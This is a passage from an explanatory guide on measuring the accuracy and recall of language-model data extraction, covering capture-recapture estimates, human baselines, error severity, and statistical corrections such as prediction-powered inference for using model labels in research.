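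A failed rule shows that something is wrong, though the mistake may be in the document. Passing is much weaker evidence that the values are correct. In the trial report, all three wrong values would pass, because 4 March is a real date, Pfizer is a real company, and 21 patients with nausea is possible in a trial of 124. Jin and colleagues found that rules added little, because the wrong values had the right format and the documents contained no numbers with checksums. They also told the model in the prompt that gross equals net plus tax, which may have weakened that rule as a check, since a model can make its numbers add up without reading them correctly.

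Totals are especially useful because they can reveal omissions. If the article reported 22 cases of side effects in total, the model's list would fail the check because it adds up to 28. A reviewer would then find both the wrong nausea count and the missing rash record. But two errors can cancel out, and most fields have no total.

### Estimating what the system missed

A team without a list of everything in the documents can combine the findings of several extractors. The competition that Surdeanu describes had too many documents for people to read them all and write a complete answer key. The organisers pooled the answers of all the systems with those of human annotators who had searched the same collection, and assessors checked each answer. A system's recall was the share of the pool's correct answers that it had found.

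Relative recall is the share of the pooled correct answers that a system or annotator found. True recall is lower because the pool leaves out correct answers that nobody found. The human annotators, from the data organisation LDC, had a precision of 86% but a recall of only 57%, so the systems had found many correct answers that the annotators missed. The best system's recall was 33%.

A pool also puts later systems at a disadvantage. Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues (2017), in *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*, point out that a new system loses points for correct answers that no earlier system gave. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect for search systems by removing the results that only one family of models had found. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems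 across three datasets but none on a fourth. Judging each new system's additional results corrected all 19 reversals. For extraction, this remedy means checking the new values against the documents, adding the correct ones to the pool and recalculating the recall of every earlier system.

#### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates how many items none of the extractors found. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. Webster and Kemp note that the method works for any search by two or more people.

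Suppose extractor A finds 80 correct items and extractor B finds 70, with 60 in common. Together they have found 80 + 70 − 60, or 90. B found 60 of A's 80 items, or 75%. If B is equally good at finding the items that A missed, its 70 items are 75% of the total:

total = 80 × 70 / 60 = 93

So there are about three items that neither extractor found. Estimated recall is 86% for A and 75% for B, compared with 89% and 78% if the pool of 90 were complete. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 90 to 98.

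The calculation assumes that the two extractors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find an item because A found it. This assumption usually fails when some items are harder to find than others. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 items, 20 of them in a blurred appendix that neither extractor can read. Each extractor independently finds 72 of the other 80 items (90%), and about 65 items are found by both. The estimated total is then 80, which omits the whole appendix, and the estimated recall is 90% when the true figure is 72%.

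When both extractors miss the same hard items, the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall is too high. Language models share errors, so treating the estimated number of missed items as a minimum is safer. Extractors that work in different ways, such as a model and a person using keyword search, should give a better estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one extractor reads mostly tables and the other mostly prose, because they will have few items in common. False items also raise the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows for text searches of a computer-checked proof. If ten of A's 80 items were invented and B returned none of them, removing them would lower the estimate from 93 to 82. A team should check the items against the documents before making the estimate. It should also match them carefully, because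 counting "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different items reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

With more than two extractors, a team can use Chao's estimator. If f₁ items were found by exactly one extractor and f₂ by exactly two, then

items that all missed ≥ about f₁² / (2f₂)

For example, if 12 items were found once and 8 twice, at least about nine more are probably missing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many useful prompt additions its search has not yet found, and warns that the estimate applies only to that search method. Likewise, ten runs of one model can show what further runs of that model would find, but not what else is in the document.

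People can also check for omissions by taking a random sample of the fields that a system left blank and searching the documents for the values. If a system leaves 2,000 fields blank, and people find a value for 10 of a sample of 200, it has probably missed about 100 values. Each check takes longer than confirming a returned value, because the person may have to read the whole document to be sure that it doesn't contain the value. This method also misses records that the system left out of a list entirely, because they leave no blank fields to check.

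## Are the extracted data accurate enough to use?

Suppose a team tests its system and finds that 90% of the extracted values are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how well people would have done the same job and how the team plans to use the data.

### The human baseline

In a fair comparison, people and the model work on the same documents, and the evaluator scores both against a reference that neither produced. Many studies instead use the human data as the reference, so the people score 100% by definition and each of their mistakes counts against the model.

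*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per paper. Two medical students extracted the reference data independently, and a surgical resident checked the result. The same resident then graded the models' answers without blinding.

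GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 328 of the 384 fields (85.4%) and Gemini on 326 (84.9%), according to the counts in the paper's table. By the same counts, at least one of them was fully correct on 339 fields (88.3%), so always picking the better of the two answers would gain only about three percentage points over GPT-5.2 alone. The paper gives 95.1% instead of 88.3%, and recommends using both models for that reason. Of the 45 fields that neither model got fully right, both were partly right on 28 and both were wrong on 15.

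Some studies give people and the model different documents. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, doctors extracted data from the records of 1,366 breast cancer patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted data from those of another 1,734. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from differences between the two groups of patients.

Flatiron Health, a company that builds research datasets from cancer patients' health records, uses a better design. It had experts and a language model extract data on the progression of 14 types of cancer. According to the trade publication 1stOncology, Flatiron scored both the model and one expert against a second expert's data, and their F1 scores were similar. The second expert's mistakes lower both scores, so the comparison is still informative, although the first expert may share some of them.

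Fink and colleagues compared how well eight radiologists, a rule-based program and 22 language models extracted data from CT reports. Falcon3-10B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the radiologists and 0.81 for the rule-based program. Yet Falcon and the radiologists both got 99.5% of entries right. The radiologists probably made more of their mistakes on rare values, and such mistakes lower F1 more if it is averaged over the possible values.

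For about 98% of the entries, the ground truth in that study is the rule-based program's own output, so the program could lose points only on the rest. The highest-scoring system (F1 0.99) has the same advantage because it keeps the program's valid answers and uses a model only for the others. Falcon and the radiologists did not have this advantage. Fink and colleagues audited 400 of the accepted entries and found no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 0.75%. But Falcon and the radiologists were each marked wrong on only 0.5% of entries, so the audit can't rule out that some of those answers were correct.

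Other studies compared people working alone with people who could see a model's output. In a pilot for *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers each did 360 extraction tasks from clinical trials and were given the model's answers for a randomly assigned half. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* tested a tool that reads the charts of eye-surgery patients.

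| Material | People alone | Model alone | People with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT reports (F1) | 0.92 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Clinical trials (accuracy) | 80% | not reported | 85% |
| Eye-surgery charts (accuracy) | 82% | 93% to 96%, depending on the task | 97% |

The human reviewers of the eye-surgery charts did worst on tasks such as finding complications after surgery (79%), especially when a patient had made many visits. Fatigue doesn't affect a model reading a long chart, so we would expect a model to help most with these tasks. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* also found that people who verified a model's output were more accurate than people who worked alone.

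Small trials can't establish whether extracted data are accurate enough to use. Ishikane and colleagues found no errors with or without the model's help, but they scored only 9 items in one group and 11 in the other. Those results are compatible with true error rates as high as 28% and 24%, respectively.

#### "As good as people" can mean very different things

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested a model on 4,214 answers that hospitals had to supply to clinical registries. Two experienced abstractors agreed with each other on about 98% of the questions, and the model exactly matched their consensus on 87%. The consensus differs from each abstractor's answers on only about 2% of questions, so the model could hardly have matched either abstractor on more than about 89%, which is clearly less than they matched each other.

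*Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026) asked two people and a model which of 199 records named a relevant group of study participants. The model's F1 was 0.82 against the first person and 0.65 against the second, while the two people's F1 against each other was 0.69. The paper concludes that the model performed within the range of human agreement. But the figures imply that one person marked 45 records and the other 30, with only 26 in common. Matching such low agreement is not much of an achievement, and the team should first clarify what counts as relevant.

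The registry study also shows why accuracy has to be compared field by field. Among the 157 questions with at least 20 answers to score, accuracy ranged from 12% to 100%. The model's average accuracy was 96.1% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or experienced a certain event, but 62.0% on questions about when something happened. A hospital could reasonably let the model answer the first kind of question and leave questions about timing to its staff.

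### Severity and repeatability

Accuracy counts every error equally, but the consequences of errors can differ greatly. Suppose 100 trials all used a dose of 15 mg, and a model extracts 99 of the doses correctly but returns the last as 15 g. The accuracy is 99%, but the average extracted dose is about 165 mg. If the model had returned "15 milligrams" instead, a program that requires exact matches would also count one error, but the average would be correct.

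In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) at the UK's public health agency tested Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, on 173 fields from 24 studies of measures against COVID-19. They graded errors by severity. A major error misrepresented the study badly enough to damage the review, while a minor error did not affect the review's results. Reviewers also judged whether each answer was acceptable. An answer was acceptable if any mistake in it was one a human reviewer might reasonably make and did not mislead readers.

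Overall, 42% of the answers were accurate, 28% had minor errors, 21% had major errors, and 1% were hallucinated. The reviewers accepted 68%. The difference between accurate and acceptable was largest for the field that lists a study's outcomes:

| Field | Studies | Accurate | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| Study design | 21 | 15 | 19 |
| Time period | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Outcomes | 24 | 1 | 12 |

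Grading the severity of errors is useful, but the standard here is an imagined human reviewer. Nobody measured how often real reviewers made such mistakes, because the reviewers' data served as the reference. A better test would mix human and model answers and grade them together. The system also gave Llama only selected passages of each article, so some errors may come from the passage selection.

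In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on the 36 studies behind five questions in Japan's sepsis guidelines. The models extracted background fields, which describe the patients and treatments, and outcome cells, which hold numbers such as deaths. Each extraction was run three times, two to six weeks apart.

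| Model | Background without error | Outcomes without error | Outcomes consistent across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable. A background field counted as error-free if roughly 80% or more of its information was correct, but an outcome had to have the right numbers. Part of the drop from background to outcomes therefore comes from the stricter rule for outcomes.

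Most of Gemini's errors on outcomes were missing values. Asking it to review and improve its own answer raised the share without errors from 27.8% to 63.0%, but increased the time per article from 36 to 62 seconds. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference to the background fields. Newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so we can learn little from these results about how to prompt them.

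Gemini was also more consistent on outcomes than ChatGPT-4o, although it was less than half as accurate.

Simmons and colleagues repeated each extraction ten times with the model's randomness setting close to zero. On average, only 7.1 of the ten answers were identical. Some answers differed only in wording, which would not affect a review, but others differed in the values. People vary too, although the radiologists in the CT study were highly consistent when they unknowingly labelled the same 20 reports twice (kappa 0.97).

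If answers change between runs, another team can't reproduce a dataset by running the same prompt. The team that made the dataset should save the raw outputs, and can rerun the extraction to see whether its conclusions change. Oami and colleagues used the models' public web interfaces and did not control the version, so model updates may explain some of the changes between their sessions.

### Why accuracy does not settle fitness for use

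Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 articles report a certain side effect, and the true share, or prevalence, is 10%. The model's sensitivity is 0.90, meaning it finds 90% of the articles that report the side effect. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning it correctly answers "no" for 95% of the others.

The model finds 90 of the 100 articles that report the side effect and wrongly marks 45 of the other 900. It is right on 90 + 855 = 945 articles, so its accuracy is 94.5%. But it marks 135 articles, so the researcher would estimate a prevalence of 13.5%, more than a third above the true 10%. The false positives outnumber the misses because nine times as many articles don't report the side effect as do.

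Models with the same accuracy can give very different estimates:

| Model | Missed | Wrongly marked | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45 | 94.5% | 0.77 | 13.5% |
| B | 28 | 27 | 94.5% | 0.72 | 9.9% |
| C | 55 | 0 | 94.5% | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Model A has the highest F1, but model B gives the best estimate because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. Model A is the better choice for finding articles to read.

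Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true prevalence = (estimated prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. The same correction applies to an LLM judge that accepts some wrong values and rejects some right ones.

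The result depends heavily on the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would give a corrected prevalence of 12.1%, and assuming 0.93 would give 7.8%. The two rates also have to hold for the documents being studied. A specificity measured on short abstracts may be too high for full articles, which mention many more side effects in passing.

#### Errors that depend on what the researcher is studying

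Researchers often use extracted data to compare groups. Suppose 30% of the articles in journal X and 10% of those in journal Y share their data. If the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both journals, the estimates will be 30.5% and 13.5%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 17, but the estimate for journal X is still higher. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the true difference is always multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. If the journals don't differ, the estimates will on average show no difference.

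Now suppose both journals have a true share of 20%, but journal X prints its data-sharing statements in a box on the first page while journal Y puts them in the small print at the end. The model's sensitivity is 0.95 for X and 0.60 for Y, and its specificity is still 0.95 for both. The extracted shares are then 23% for X and 16% for Y. The researcher would conclude that journal X does more to encourage sharing, but the difference comes entirely from the layout. Extracting from more articles would only make the false difference look more certain.

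Evaluators can find the problem in this example only by measuring errors separately for each group they plan to compare, because the average accuracy of 91.5% doesn't show it.

If a model's errors in a numerical outcome are random and average zero, they add noise to an average but do not bias it. Random errors in a variable used to explain something else make the estimated relationship weaker than the true one. For example, if random errors in the extracted dose have a quarter of the variance of the true doses, the estimated effect of an extra milligram will be about 20% too small. If errors are more common in high-dose trials, the estimate can be too large or too small.

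Flatiron's VALID framework for validating extracted data is useful here because it checks more than the accuracy of individual fields. In *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts: comparing each variable with expert extraction, checking for inconsistent or implausible values, and repeating an analysis with the model's data to see whether the results match those from human data or an outside standard. They also calculate accuracy separately for demographic groups.

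In the study of 14 cancers, the model's data and the experts' data gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived without their disease progressing. This comparison is closer to what a researcher needs to know than an F1 score is. But an overall estimate can be right because errors in two groups of patients cancel out, and a match on this outcome is little evidence that the data are accurate enough to analyze side effects, so each new use of the data may need its own check.

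### How often do model labels change a conclusion?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels from language models lead to the same conclusions as human labels. Eighteen models labelled texts for 37 tasks from 21 published social science studies. The paper compares the conclusions from the two sets of labels for each of 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

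The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. For GPT-4o, the details were:

- when human labels showed no significant difference, the model's labels showed one 26% of the time
- when human labels showed a difference, the model's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time
- when both found a difference in the same direction, its size was off by 41% on average

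The overall risk of 31% is the average of the 26% for false findings and the 36% for missed or reversed ones. Guessing the conclusions at random would give a risk of about 62%.

Higher accuracy made wrong conclusions less likely but did not rule them out. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93% but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion also had no significant correlation with how well human annotators agreed on a task, so clear instructions and consistent annotators do not ensure that a model's labels are safe to use in statistical analysis.

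These rates are probably higher than ordinary extraction would produce today. Many of the tasks required judgement, such as identifying a text's ideology, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The measure is also strict, because it treats a result as true or false depending on whether the human labels give a p-value below 0.05. A small change in the labels can move the p-value from 0.049 to 0.051, and the risk of a false finding rose to nearly 70% near the threshold. Even 1,000 human labels, used alone in place of the full set, led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

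Even so, the study shows that researchers can't assume small labelling errors will average out. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a simulation. A regression on labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Researchers can also get the conclusion they want by choosing which model and prompt to use. By trying several models and prompt wordings, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where there was none using the human labels. They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

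### Correcting an estimate with a gold sample

A random sample of gold labels can remove the bias. Take the average of the model's labels over all the documents. Then have people label a random sample, and calculate how far the model's labels are from theirs on average:

corrected estimate = average of the model's labels over all documents + average of (gold − model) in the sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives this method its current name and extends it to medians and regressions. The version for averages is an older technique from survey statistics.

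Suppose the researcher has 10,000 articles, and model A marks 13.5% of them as reporting the side effect. People label a random 400 of these:

| | Gold: yes | Gold: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 36 | 18 |
| Model: no | 4 | 342 |

In the sample, the gold label minus the model's label is +1 for the 4 articles the model missed, −1 for the 18 it wrongly marked, and 0 for the rest. These differences average (4 − 18) / 400, or −3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 13.5% − 3.5%, or 10%.

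The 95% margin of error comes from both parts of the calculation, where n is the size of the sample and N the number of articles:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (gold − model) / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here that is 1.96 × √(0.0538 / 400 + 0.1168 / 10,000), or 2.4 points. The three possible estimates are:

| Data used | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 13.5% | ±0.7 |
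| Gold sample only | 10.0% | ±2.9 |
| Both, with the correction | 10.0% | ±2.4 |

The first margin is the narrowest, but it covers only chance variation between articles, not the model's errors, so the true value is far outside it. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 620 gold labels, so the 10,000 model labels saved the team roughly 220 gold labels. This gain is useful but much smaller than one might expect from so many model labels.

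The gain depends on the model's accuracy. At a prevalence of 10%, if the model is wrong on more than about 9% of articles, the simple correction is less precise than the gold sample alone, unless the model's errors are strongly one-sided. The corrected estimate would still be unbiased, but the team would do better to use the gold sample alone.

#### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a related method for regressions, which they call design-based supervised learning. It first trains a small statistical model on the gold sample to predict the gold label from the language model's label and other facts about the document. If the language model's labels are poor, the small model learns to give them little weight. Each document then gets a corrected value:

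corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (gold − prediction)

R is 1 if people labelled the document and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the document would be in the sample. With a sample of 400 from 10,000 articles, π is 0.04, so each difference between a prediction and its gold label counts 25 times. If the prediction is 1 and the gold label is 0, the corrected value is 1 − 25, or −24. That makes no sense as a label for one article, but the corrected values are right on average, and the researcher can use them in a regression as usual.

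Since π can differ between documents, the team can sample more heavily from groups it wants to compare. In the example with two journals, it could label 200 articles from each. The correction would then account for the model missing more statements in journal Y, and the false difference would disappear, apart from random error.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. In one, a model labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated directly from its labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval contained the true share in less than 1% of simulations. With 100 gold labels, the corrected interval contained the true share in 96% of simulations. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the gold labels alone.

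#### What the correction requires

The gold sample must be random, and every document must have a known, nonzero chance of being included. Documents already labelled for another project don't meet this requirement, nor does a sample of only the cases that were difficult for the model. *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* used a suitable sample. A model extracted data on 7,756 breast cancer cases, and five oncologists checked a random 366 of them.

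The gold labels must also be correct, because the method counts every difference from them as a model error. In Courvoisier and colleagues' rheumatology study, for example, a correction based on the original labels would have left the estimated share of drug trials about 3.5 percentage points too high, however good the model was. In the breast cancer study, a senior oncologist rechecked only 37 of the 366 cases.

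The team also shouldn't use the gold sample to improve the prompt, or the correction will be too small. If each document supplies several values, the margin has to allow for errors that cluster within documents.

Corrected intervals are wider than uncorrected ones, so they miss more real differences. Baumann and colleagues found that mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false findings 30% to 38% of the time. One correction method brought this down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Corrected intervals are wider because a few hundred gold labels contain limited information, and the uncorrected analysis overstates how much there is.

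In their tests, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that included model labels. The gains that Egami and colleagues report from adding model labels were modest and depend on how well the model does the task, which may explain the apparent conflict. A team can calculate the margin of error with and without model labels on its own sample, and use the method with the narrower margin.

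### Thresholds for different uses

For search, omissions matter most, because a user will never see a document that the system failed to mark. False positives matter much less, since the user can open those documents and discard them. Model A would be quite good for this purpose, although a third of the articles it marks don't report the side effect. A lawyer who must find every contract with a certain clause would need a sensitivity well above 0.90 and could tolerate even more false positives.

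For statistics on many documents, extracted data are accurate enough if the error in the final estimate is small compared with the difference the researcher wants to detect. A corrected estimate with a margin of error of 2.4 points is accurate enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, but not 10% from 11%. No threshold for per-cell accuracy is sufficient by itself, because a model with 85% accuracy and a good gold sample can support a sound conclusion, while a model with 95% accuracy and no gold sample may not.

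A systematic review may combine only ten trials, so one wrong number can change its result, and there are too few trials for a statistical correction. Here it makes sense to use a model as a second reader and check the article again wherever the model and a person disagree. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* set its target for this role before the test, which prevents a team from choosing a target to fit its results. The model met the target, with 92.4% of its answers correct or satisfactory and 5.2% false. False answers were more common when the article didn't report the item, so a reviewer should be especially careful with values that only the model found.

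Decisions about one person need the strictest standard, because a correction can fix the estimated share of applicants with a top grade but can't show which applicant's grade is wrong. In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, Schubert and Bießmann (2026) tested open models on the academic transcripts of 100 applicants to a German master's programme, a use that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. The models had to list each relevant course with its subject, grade and credits. The best of 35 set-ups had an F1 of 0.51, and about three quarters scored below 0.25.

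A course counted as correct in that test only if all its details matched exactly, and the study included no proprietary models, so better results are possible. But even an excellent system would make too many mistakes to decide alone. A transcript in this set has about ten relevant courses, each with a grade and a credit value, which makes about 20 values. If a system got 99% of these values right and its errors were independent, about 18% of applicants would have at least one wrong value.

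The university would therefore need a person to check every grade that affects the decision against the transcript. Since people tend to accept a plausible draft, it would also help if the university showed applicants the extracted grades and let them report mistakes before it decides.
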